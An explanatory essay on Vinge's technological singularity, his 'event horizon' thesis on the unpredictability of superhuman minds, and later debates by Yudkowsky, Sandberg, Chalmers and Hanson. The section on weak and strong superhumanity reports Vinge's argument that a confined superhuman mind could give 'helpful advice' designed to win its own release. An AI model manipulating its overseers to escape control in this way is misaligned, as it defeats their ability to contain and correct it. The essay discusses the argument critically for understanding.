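# Unpredictability as a mark of superhuman intelligence: Vinge's event horizon and what came of it

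## What did Vinge claim, and how did he come to it?

The American writer Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) used the phrase "technological singularity" for the point at which technology produces minds more intelligent than any human being. He held that people living before that point cannot model what happens after it. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and wrote science fiction that won several Hugo Awards, and both jobs shaped the idea. He came to it through a story he could not write, published it in a magazine column in 1983, and argued it at length in an essay for a NASA symposium in 1993. By superhuman intelligence he meant a mind clearly better than the best humans at all kinds of thinking. He remarked in 1993 that programs already beat almost everyone at chess, but he did not treat that as the singularity.

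### Singularities and horizons

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or not smooth, often because its value becomes infinite. The expression 1/(T − t) grows without limit as the time t approaches the date T, and is undefined at T. If technology followed a curve of that shape, it would have a literal singularity on a definite date. An exponential curve has no singularity, because its value is finite on every date, however large it grows.

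Vinge's readers mostly know the word "singularity" from astrophysics. Stewart Brand explains the physics for a general audience in *The Singularity*, a chapter of his 1999 book on long-term thinking. When a large enough star dies, it collapses into something so dense that nothing can leave it, because escaping would require moving faster than light. Physicists call the boundary where light vanishes from outside view the event horizon, and the object at the centre the singularity. Brand quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down".

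An event horizon and a singularity are different things, though people often treat the two terms as one. General relativity still describes what happens to a traveller who crosses the horizon, but outsiders receive no signal from her afterwards. At the singularity, the theory itself breaks down, for the traveller as much as for anyone else. Applied to history, a horizon would limit what a particular observer can see, while a singularity would be a failure of the rules that anyone uses to predict.

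### Von Neumann and Good

The earliest known use of "singularity" for human history comes secondhand from the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. Stanislaw Ulam, his friend of twenty-five years, recalled a conversation about the ever faster pace of technology and of changes in how people live in *John von Neumann*, a memoir the American Mathematical Society printed in May 1958. The trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

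That is one sentence, paraphrased by a friend, so we shouldn't rely heavily on its wording. Ulam (1957) admitted in a letter to Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. The phrase is still suggestive, because to a mathematician an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, however close one looks. Even if you know you are near such a point, you can predict almost nothing about the value you will find. We can't tell from the paraphrase whether von Neumann intended this meaning.

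The other ancestor is I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

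Vinge later combined von Neumann's idea with Good's. According to Ulam, von Neumann expected a break in history but attributed it to ordinary technical progress. Good described superhuman minds and the feedback loop they would start, but he did not claim in that passage that people would be unable to foresee the outcome.

### The story that Campbell turned down

Vinge first met the problem while writing fiction. In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose mind is linked to a computer. The obvious and important sequel would have been about the first human with such an amplified mind, but he never wrote it. In his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he recalls that he once tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, *Analog*'s editor. Campbell's rejection letter began by telling him that he could not write this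 story, and that nobody else could either.

Vinge had simply extrapolated from existing technology and found that he reached a point where he had no basis for going further. He concluded that the problem went beyond his own talent, and that every writer who considers an intelligence greater than human runs into it.

Campbell's objection is narrow, which is a strength because it doesn't depend on accelerating curves, dates or a theory of computers. But it falls well short of the claim that made Vinge famous. An author's failure to write one character doesn't show that nobody can forecast a whole world, unless that character's ideas drive what happens in the world. Vinge supplied this missing step on a scientific panel in 1982, where he first used the term "technological singularity". In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled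 arguing that once a human-equivalent intelligence existed, things would very soon be very different, and that because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans, the result would be "in some sense unknowable".

Vinge then published a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. He lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. He compared this transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He said the prospect already made it impossible for science fiction writers to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. According to Vinge, an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war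 in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge gave the full statement ten years later, in March 1993, at a symposium in Ohio. According to NASA (1993), the symposium was meant to stimulate thinking about the technologies for exploring space over the next thousand years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told the audience that the human era might have about thirty years left.

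Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely connected to machines that they could reasonably be considered superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence. Up to a point it is, since a proof that machines cannot think would leave the biological route open. But he said the first three depend largely on better hardware, so slow hardware progress could hold back all three.

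Vinge took that possibility seriously and described how it might unfold. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress might then level off because nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain it. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". They would probably call the period a golden age, even though progress would have ended.

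Vinge thought that enhancing human intelligence, which he called Intelligence Amplification, was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. This complicates the claim about prediction, because if the first superhuman minds are amplified people, some humans will be able to follow events and others will not.

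Vinge used an analogy with evolution to argue that superhuman minds would speed up progress. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, and natural selection has to try everything out in the world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run those experiments much faster would open a gap as large as the one between humans and the lower animals. They could also work on building better minds, so each generation might arrive sooner than the last. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might come within the next century.

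Taken alone, this is an argument about speed, and speed does not make something unpredictable. A falling stone moves quickly, but anyone can say where it will land. (Vinge's phrase for the process, "an exponential runaway", does not describe a singularity in the mathematical sense.) The change in who does the inventing is what threatens prediction. A forecaster in 1900 could try to predict what engineers would build by 1950 by asking what a clever human might think of, but that method fails once the inventors are cleverer than any human.

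Vinge's evidence that people had begun to feel this came from science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Earlier writers could set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead. Now even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to a post-human age that looked close. Vinge expected the same trouble to spread to other creative work, and mentioned comic-book writers who worried about how to create a spectacle once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. He belonged to the small group of science-fiction writers he was describing, and their testimony shows that people who extrapolate for a living had lost confidence in their predictions, but not whether they were right to lose it.

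### Weak and strong superhumanity

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on molecular machines, had argued that people could keep superhuman devices behind physical barriers or rules and safely examine what they produced. Vinge disagrees. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to the outside, under masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he says, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release.

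Vinge uses the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is human in design but runs faster. He thought such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. That is plausible because, at a million times human speed, the mind would live through about 19,000 years in a single outside week, and elsewhere in the essay he supposes that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

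Vinge treats strong superhumanity as different in kind from human intelligence, though he admits that he cannot say precisely what it would be like. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. He adds that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give another result, so the point concerns the mind's design rather than brain tissue as such.

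A human could reach the same conclusions as a weakly superhuman mind, given long enough, so the obstacle to predicting it is time. Extra time might not help at all in predicting a strongly superhuman mind. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and he thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from considering the strong kind. The dog example illustrates the distinction, but it does not establish that any possible mind is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs.

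### Which part is the essence

Vinge defined the singularity by superhuman intelligence, not by unpredictability. Comparing himself with von Neumann, he writes that for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. Later in the essay, he also calls the intellectual runaway the essence of the Singularity. Both descriptions are about which minds exist and what they do. When he says that "our models must be discarded", he is describing the event that the new minds have caused.

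The name "singularity", however, comes from the consequence of superhuman minds arriving, which is that humans can't know what happens afterward. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Kelly described a singularity as the point where a function goes infinite and asked what that meant for a culture. Vinge answered without mentioning infinity. He said that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, smarter ones would soon follow and the human era would end. He called this a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

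In his 2001 remarks in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge grants that von Neumann's future would also have been unknowable, simply because technology had advanced so far, but says his own reason is that technology creates something smarter than human. On his account, then, the future can become unknowable without any superhuman mind, so unpredictability alone does not establish superhuman intelligence.

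He made a similar concession in the panel discussion that closed the 1993 symposium, transcribed in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). The moderator asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that the word "design" might have to be weakened, because nobody could do this if designing a thing meant understanding it as well as a cabinet or television they had built. He said developers of the largest software systems were already letting their tools generate partial solutions, watching what worked and doing more of that. He added that the makers would not understand the resulting creature even if it had only human intelligence, and that parents are already in that position.

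It is harder to pin down how much Vinge thought people could know about what lay beyond the event horizon, because his wording shifted. "Completely unknowable" in *Wired* became "in some sense unknowable" in the later interview. In the essay he said he had only analogies for the months after the event, but he then made several fairly definite guesses, which suggests he did not think the period was completely unknowable. Superhuman machines would not be humanity's tools, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Strongly superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far beyond speech or writing, and could copy and merge pieces of themselves. The new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, but he thought some notions of ethics would still apply.

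Another speaker at the symposium, the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec, hardly acknowledged such a limit on prediction. He described a distant future in which machine minds trade computing space, hire agents, use banks and fail when they produce too little. He argued from selection that, whatever such minds are like, the ones that expand most will come to dominate. According to the notes of his workshop in the NASA volume, the audience asked whether competitive instincts would survive in entities "whose intelligence is beyond human comprehension", but the notes record no agreement.

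### Who said "event horizon"

Many people now call Vinge's claim the event-horizon thesis, and a later classification of views on the singularity into three schools uses that label for his school. The phrase does not appear in his 1993 essay. There he describes an opaque wall, and he uses a shock wave in a compressible flow to illustrate how the event draws nearer as progress speeds up. His 1983 column does mention a black hole, but Vinge refers to the singularity at its centre rather than its event horizon.

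The event horizon image seems to have come from Stewart Brand. Late in 1993 he guest-edited an issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that included a revised version of Vinge's text, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993). In his introduction, Brand wonders whether humanity is approaching "a metaphorical 'event horizon'" past which everything becomes unrecognisable. These words appeared directly above Vinge's byline, within nine months of the symposium. Brand used the image again in 1999 to describe a society in which some people ride new technology over the horizon and out of sight, while the rest feel its pull but can no longer see it. Later writers left Brand out. *The Limits of Perception*, an online essay about Vinge, says that Vinge himself "likened it to an event horizon".

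Brand's image is arguably the better one for what Vinge meant, because a horizon exists relative to an observer. The difficulty Vinge describes is also relative, since it arises because the minds doing the inventing exceed the minds doing the forecasting. He gives no reason to think that the superhuman minds would find their own world unintelligible. But the image is misleading in that no signal crosses a black hole's horizon from the inside, while Vinge, judging by his own guesses, thought that a little could be made out.

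### Vinge's Law and the novels

Later writers condensed Campbell's rejection letter into what they call Vinge's Law, the rule that an author cannot write a character who is smarter than the author. If a plot needs a genius to get out of a locked room, the author has to think of the escape before writing it, so the character's best idea can be no better than the author's.

Novelists can use tricks to portray characters smarter than themselves. An author can spend a month on a plan that the character forms in a second. An author also controls the setting, and can leave a flaw in a lock for the character to find. Or the author can say that a plan was brilliant and skip the details. The first trick imitates weak superhumanity rather well, since it passes off slow human thought as fast human thought, but none of these tricks shows the reader a strongly superhuman train of thought.

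Vinge mostly arranged his books so that he never had to depict superhuman intelligence. The singularity is central to *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), but the characters miss it because they are inside "bobbles", devices that isolate them from time. They come out to an Earth without people. As Brand retells it, they reconstruct what they can from the record, which shows that innovations that once took years were taking months, then days, and then it stops. They never learn for certain where everyone went.

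*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) changes the laws of nature instead. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry, its galaxy has concentric zones that limit how much intelligence can exist in each. Minds cannot exist in the Unthinking Depths at the core. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where only limited AI is possible. Superhuman AIs can function in the Beyond. Past its outer edge lies the Transcend, which the entry calls unknowable and where intelligence tends towards the godlike. Vinge could keep his human-scale adventure, with starships and interstellar civilisations, by setting most of it where physics rules out the minds he could not write. The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place wholly inside the Slow Zone. *Rainbows End* (2006), set in near-future California, includes a character called Rabbit who may be a machine mind. Rabbit appears only as a projected image,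 and Vinge never tells the reader what Rabbit is.

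## How does the event-horizon idea differ from accelerating change and an intelligence explosion?

By 2007, people were using the word "singularity" for several different claims. On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to separate them into three schools of thought, giving each a core claim and a much bolder strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
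|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | People expect about as much change as they have lived through, but technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up. | Technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can date future inventions, including AI, fairly precisely. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, and Alvin Toffler with a question mark |
| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will be far weirder than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
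| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop in which smarter minds make themselves smarter still. | The loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces minds vastly beyond humans before it reaches physical limits. | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, calls his version of accelerating change the law of accelerating returns. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, summarises it in a 2010 survey (*An overview of models of technological singularity*). Each stage of technology supplies better methods for building the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, but a new one replaces it and the exponential growth continues. This could happen without any mind smarter than a human.

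The chain reaction in Yudkowsky's strong claim depends on k, the number of further improvements of similar size that a mind finds as a result of each improvement to it. If k is 0.9, the first improvement leads to nine more in total and the process dies out. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements, and growth continues until something stops it. A mind could be smarter than any human and still have a k below one.

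### A forecast for 2099

Yudkowsky holds that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example of a contradiction is extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099.

For example, suppose a forecaster in 2007 assumes that the computing power a dollar buys will double every two years. That gives 46 doublings by 2099, so she predicts that a dollar will then buy about seventy trillion times as much computing. Suppose also that superhuman AI arrives in 2045, which the discussion site LessWrong gives as the year Kurzweil expects the singularity.

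If strong accelerating change is true, her forecast should be about right. If the strong event horizon is true, the forecast is worthless, because after 2045 the engineers are minds that nobody in 2007 could predict. If the strong intelligence explosion is true, the forecast is far too slow. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes an early argument for this last view in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work. Once the designers themselves run on computers, they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. On this schedule, the 27 doublings remaining in 2045 would be finished by 2049, half a century early, unless physical limits intervened.

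Yudkowsky himself made that argument in 1996. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing its reasoning from hardware trends. But the argument suggests that accelerating change and an intelligence explosion are less opposed than the 2007 division implies. An explosion breaks Moore's law if the law means one doubling every two calendar years. But if it means one doubling for every two years of designers' work, the law leads to an explosion once the designers speed up, and the forecaster's mistake would be to count calendar years instead.

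She can't easily tell from past data which clock is right. In a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg reproduces, computer performance V grows as e^X, where X is the stock of technical knowledge. While human engineers work unaided, knowledge grows at a steady rate, X′ = 1, and performance follows V = e^t, which is ordinary Moore's law. If computers add to the work in proportion to their performance, the equation becomes X′ = 1 + e^X, and the solution, V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), goes to infinity at t = 0.

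With a doubling time of two years, this second curve is less than 1% above the ordinary one fourteen years before it goes to infinity, and about 55% above it three years before. The data would therefore look like Moore's law until very late. Moravec thought it far too optimistic to assume that performance grows exponentially with knowledge, but he found that performance also goes to infinity in finite time under several milder assumptions. Sandberg concludes that historical trends probably can't support or refute either an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because anyone who fits a curve to them already assumes that any singularity comes from a process under way today.

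Kurzweil was reluctant to accept Moravec's argument in full. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, he argued that knowledge might feed back on itself only weakly, with the value of a network of n users growing as n log n. The resulting growth, X′ = X(1 + log X), is faster than exponential but finite on every date. If the logarithm is squared, the equation has a mathematical singularity, meaning that X becomes infinite at a finite date. The two schools therefore disagree partly about how strong this feedback is, which nobody has measured well.

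### The explosion is itself a prediction

Yudkowsky spells out how strong accelerating change conflicts with each of the other two strong claims, but he doesn't work through the conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The strong intelligence explosion claim is that once superhuman minds exist, they will rapidly improve until they reach physical limits. Anyone who accepts this can predict that by 2099 minds far beyond the human level will exist, that they will have got there quickly, and that their hardware will be about as good as physics allows. If the future after 2045 is absolutely unpredictable, none of these predictions is justified.

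Strictly, the strong event horizon rules out the modest core claim of the explosion school as well as its more dramatic version, because even the core claim relies on a guess about what smarter minds will choose to do. For example, Yudkowsky asks what people whose brains were linked to computers would do with their extra intelligence, and answers that "one good bet" is that they would design the next generation of the links.

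One solution is to distinguish the size of the change from its content. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes inherent unpredictability in its definition and argues that this is consistent with expecting profound change. People can reasonably expect superintelligent beings to have ideas beyond human conception without being able to name any of them. This seems right, but it supports only a weaker version of the event horizon, because saying the change will be profound is already a prediction, and saying it will come soon would be another.

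The strong claim's conclusion doesn't follow from its premise, because the premise is about what a superhuman mind would do and the conclusion covers everything about the future. A forecaster may have no idea what circuits a superhuman engineer will design in 2099 and still be confident that no signal in them will travel faster than light. If the conclusion covers only the engineer's choices, most of the conflict with the explosion school disappears. The remaining question is whether people could foresee the engineer's choice to improve itself.

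The year 2099 is also a poor test of the event horizon, because a 92-year forecast would probably be poor even if nobody ever built a superhuman mind. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) pointed out on a mailing list that prediction gets harder the further ahead one looks, whatever the dates, and that talk of a singularity seemed to require a special time. A cleaner test would compare forecasts of equal length. If the event-horizon idea is right and superhuman AI arrives in 2045, two-year forecasts made in 2044 should be much worse than two-year forecasts made in 2040. Accelerating change alone would also make the later forecasts somewhat worse, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden drop in accuracy.

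### Whether the core claims need each other

The core claims fit together much better. Accelerating technology would bring superhuman minds sooner, and those minds could then speed technology up further. The more they improved themselves, the stranger the world would become. But none of the core claims implies another. Technology could accelerate for a century without producing a mind smarter than a human. A few enhanced people could make the world very strange without ever building anything smarter than themselves. An intelligence explosion could follow decades of stagnant hardware if someone found a much better algorithm.

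Chalmers takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but rejects the hardware argument for it. He thinks the biggest bottleneck in AI is software, and says that hardware extrapolation is "not a good guide". Critics do not always notice this distinction. In a piece on the IEET website about a talk by Chalmers, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci describes Chalmers's argument as a projection of growing computer power, and objects that extrapolation is a bad method unless one understands the underlying causes. He adds that Chalmers, when asked, denied having used the word "extrapolation". Pigliucci's objection is strong against strong accelerating change but weak against the argument in Chalmers's paper, which depends on whether machines that are better than people at designing machines would design even better ones.

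*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay hosted by the University of Southern California, confuses the ideas in the opposite direction. It explains the name "singularity" by a function that goes to infinity, and says this function is the rate of progress, which Kurzweil takes to be exponential. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend and the name come from different ideas. Yudkowsky called this kind of mixture "Singularity paste".

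### Other ways to divide the subject

By 1998, before Yudkowsky divided up the subject, Sandberg had distinguished three kinds of singularity, none of which was an intelligence explosion. In a transcension, people turn themselves into something completely different and unknowable, through enhancement or by copying their minds onto computers. At an inflection point, progress on an S-shaped curve is at its fastest and begins to slow. Past a prediction horizon, events are too weird for people today to predict or understand. A transcension might well coincide with a prediction horizon, but a transcension is a change in people, whereas a prediction horizon is a limit on what observers can know beforehand.

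Sandberg's 2010 survey gives an argument for the inflection point, so Yudkowsky seems too quick to dismiss it as a mere definition with no premises or consequences of its own. The argument is that the universe may contain only a finite number of useful facts, and that the remaining ones become harder to find. Knowledge X would then follow the logistic equation X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is everything that can be known. It would grow almost exponentially at first, fastest when half of K is known, and then more and more slowly. A forecaster who extended the early part of that curve to 2099 would badly overestimate later growth. One analysis in the survey puts the midpoint for physics at 1925, which would mean that physics has already passed its singularity in this sense.

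In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated verticality (progress so fast that its curve is nearly vertical), superintelligence, and unpredictability. His division is finer than Yudkowsky's schools, since the event-horizon thesis combines superintelligence with unpredictability and the strong explosion thesis combines it with verticality. This makes it easier to consider each effect separately. Superintelligence alone need not make the 2099 forecast wrong, for example, because if each hardware improvement was harder to find than the last, very clever engineers might only maintain the existing trend. Bostrom doubted unpredictability and regretted that some people had made it part of the definition.

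Sandberg's 2010 survey lists nine meanings of "technological singularity". Besides those already mentioned, they include a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and literally infinite progress, which he says few people, if any, find plausible. He thinks the three most important groupings are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He credits Bostrom with noticing them first.

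Sandberg's "prediction horizon" category allows two causes, rapid change and superhuman intelligence. The only quantitative model he places in it is Hamacher's model of a market in which suppliers and buyers repeatedly adjust quantity and price. For some supply and demand curves, the sequence of prices becomes chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's market grow exponentially and make long-range forecasts useless. This requires neither rapid change nor superhuman intelligence, so a limit on prediction is not necessarily a sign of a superior mind. The survey contains no mathematical model of the limit Vinge had in mind.

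Chalmers sorts uses of the word "singularity" from loose to strict. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. His own work uses a moderate sense, in which a singularity is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He calls Yudkowsky's taxonomy useful, but none of his own senses properly covers the event horizon. Unpredictability appears only in the loose sense, where it results from the speed of change, whereas Vinge expected it because smarter minds would be doing the inventing.

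Chalmers's definitions make the argument easier to examine. He uses AI for machines at or above the level of an average human, AI+ for machines more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and he argues from each level to the next. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller improvements would converge to a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers points out that his definitions require each generation to exceed the last by at least some fixed amount. This leaves critics a specific premise to dispute, that each generation would be able to build a successor that much better.

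In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), David Thorstad argues that the claim that self-improving AI systems would soon surpass ordinary people's intelligence many times over rests on implausible assumptions about growth. If he is right, there is good reason to doubt the strong explosion thesis. The core event-horizon claim could still be true, because minds that took two hundred years to surpass humans might do things that people today could not foresee.

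### Does Vinge belong in his own school?

Yudkowsky names Vinge as the only advocate of the event horizon, and treats that thesis as the original meaning of "singularity". Vinge's 1993 essay is harder to classify. He opens it by calling the acceleration of technological progress "the central feature of this century". Sandberg regards its later passage on runaway progress as a restatement of Good. He classifies the essay's model under accelerating change, self-improving technology and infinite progress. He does not list it under the prediction horizon, although he names Vinge elsewhere as that idea's proponent.

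In September 1998, Vinge told his critics that his point came down to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither claim is about how fast things happen afterwards. He treated a fast transition (a hard takeoff) and a slow one (a soft takeoff) as separate scenarios, though he thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome. In a reply that Hanson quotes, he also described verticality as "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence".

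Hanson was not satisfied, because he thought timing was what made Vinge's view distinctive. He argued that most people would accept that minds might become unimaginably different over a billion years, whereas Vinge was suggesting that it could happen within a few years. This is a good objection, because if the transition took a million years, each generation might understand the next well enough that nobody would need to talk about a horizon. Yudkowsky's classification fits Vinge's position in September 1998 fairly well. It fits the 1993 essay less well, since much of its argument depends on speed.

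The name "event horizon" fits Vinge's view less well than the claim it stands for. In another message that month, he agreed that a person who became superhuman would more properly see the change as a horizon, but said he preferred "singularity". He thought "horizon" suggested a change like earlier technological ones, which human minds had been flexible enough to absorb, and implied that the same person would exist on both sides. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child, where it seems odd to say that the embryo has simply moved on to better things.

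Vinge continued to combine the ideas. In 2005 he spoke at a conference called Accelerating Change, and in his notes for the talk he asked the audience to assume a few more decades of exponential improvement in computing. He said the likely result was creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. The hardware trend explains why superhuman minds might arrive, but forecasters can't use it to predict what 2099 would be like once they have.

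Sorting claims into schools can hide this kind of dependence. The 2012 blog post *the singularity overview and framework*, which attempts a similar sorting, warns that breaking the topic into separate theses risks overlooking important connections between them. For Vinge's thesis, the most important connection is between the explosion and the horizon. If self-improvement stopped just above the level of the best human scientists, forecasters might be dealing with little more than very talented colleagues. If improvement continues, the horizon becomes much more plausible. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Damien Broderick recalls someone suggesting to Vinge that a conscious machine might require exotic physics and so take decades longer to build. Vinge was willing to grant the delay, but asked what the machine would build five months after that.

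## Could humans understand minds smarter than their own?

Most of the event-horizon thesis concerns forecasting, but Vinge also doubted that people could understand superhuman minds once they existed. People can understand something without being able to forecast it. Meteorologists understand the physics of storms but can't forecast one a month ahead. So even if nobody could forecast what superhuman minds would do, people might still be able to study what those minds had done and make sense of it. Vinge thought they probably couldn't, arguing mainly by analogy with goldfish.

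### The goldfish argument

Vinge held that humans would stand to superhuman minds roughly as goldfish stand to humans. In a March 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand what the two men were doing that afternoon. As an argument, the analogy goes something like this:

1. A goldfish cannot understand what humans are doing, however long it watches them.
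2. Superhuman minds will be at least as far above humans as humans are above goldfish.
3. A mind cannot understand another mind that is so far above it.
4. Therefore, humans will not be able to understand superhuman minds.

The goldfish is a single example, which is thin support for a general rule about gaps between all possible minds. The claim about the size of the gap is a guess, as it was in Vinge's comparison with dogs, and it applies only to strong superhumanity.

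On the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, the programmer Hal Finney questioned even the comparison with simple animals. Insects probably don't understand anything, he argued, so their failure to understand humans tells us little. A fairer question is whether an insect's model of the world works as well on humans as it does on everything else. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is usually right, and fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living with people. By the same reasoning, humans might draw some correct conclusions about superhuman minds without understanding most of their mental life.

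This is only mildly reassuring. A butterfly that flees a collector's net has no way to avoid a pesticide, because its model covers only the kinds of danger its ancestors met.

### The exchange of 1998

Finney's message was part of *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which Hanson set up because he thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's claims. Thirteen did, including Hanson, and Vinge replied to them. Vinge, the commentators and anyone else interested then argued on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

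The thirteen included Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin. Good, Moravec, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not send comments. Extropy Online, the group's magazine, published the results. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments as a book chapter.

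Vinge noticed that these critics objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas most of his earlier critics had thought that nobody could build a machine as intelligent as a human. The exchange is unusually useful because most of the participants accepted the premise about superhuman minds and could argue about what followed from it.

Hanson was disappointed with the result. By mid-September he had conceded that Vinge's concept was not specific enough to hold people's attention, and that most of them preferred to discuss their own concepts. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a parody of the Bible, in which each expert sees the singularity in terms of his own profession. The mathematician sees models breaking down, and the economist sees a rapid but knowable revolution much like earlier ones.

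### Hanson's objection

Hanson's criticism of the goldfish argument was more successful than his attempt to focus the discussion. He asked whether minds lie on a single scale of intelligence, with each unable to understand anything much higher up. Cognitive science, computer science and other sciences that study minds describe intelligence as having many dimensions. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, rather than because of the size of the gap.

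Hanson argued that the best theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish general systems from restricted ones. A general system can express a wide range of claims and, given time, compute a huge range of results. Animals have impressive skills but can barely abstract from their experience or pass it on. Computers in 1998 had general capabilities but few useful skills. Humans combine general language with many skills, which he thought was why their inventions had spread and accumulated. If humans are already general systems, a superhuman mind could be far more capable than they are without being as incomprehensible to them as humans are to goldfish.

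On this view, whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Hanson accepted that people might need new concepts to understand the most competitive future minds, but he saw little reason to doubt that someone could explain those concepts to humans or that humans could develop them themselves. He pointed out how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

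Two months earlier, *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998) had described what the opposite view would require. People can use existing concepts to imagine many kinds of possible minds and ask which ones anyone would want to build. For superhuman minds to be incomprehensible, the world would have to start producing creatures that people can't imagine before it had produced many of those they can, and the unimagined creatures would have to be the ones that mattered. Both are possible, but neither follows from superhuman minds being very intelligent.

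Hanson also argued that humanity can understand more than any one person can. Groups already understand things that none of their members do, he said, and manage systems too complex for any individual. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, said he had often heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. Hanson concluded that human vision just fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon.

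This seems enough to defeat the goldfish argument as it stands. Humans differ from goldfish both in intelligence and in the ability to think abstractly, so the example can't show which difference prevents understanding. A good test would need two minds that both think abstractly but are very far apart in ability, and nobody had such a pair to study in 1998.

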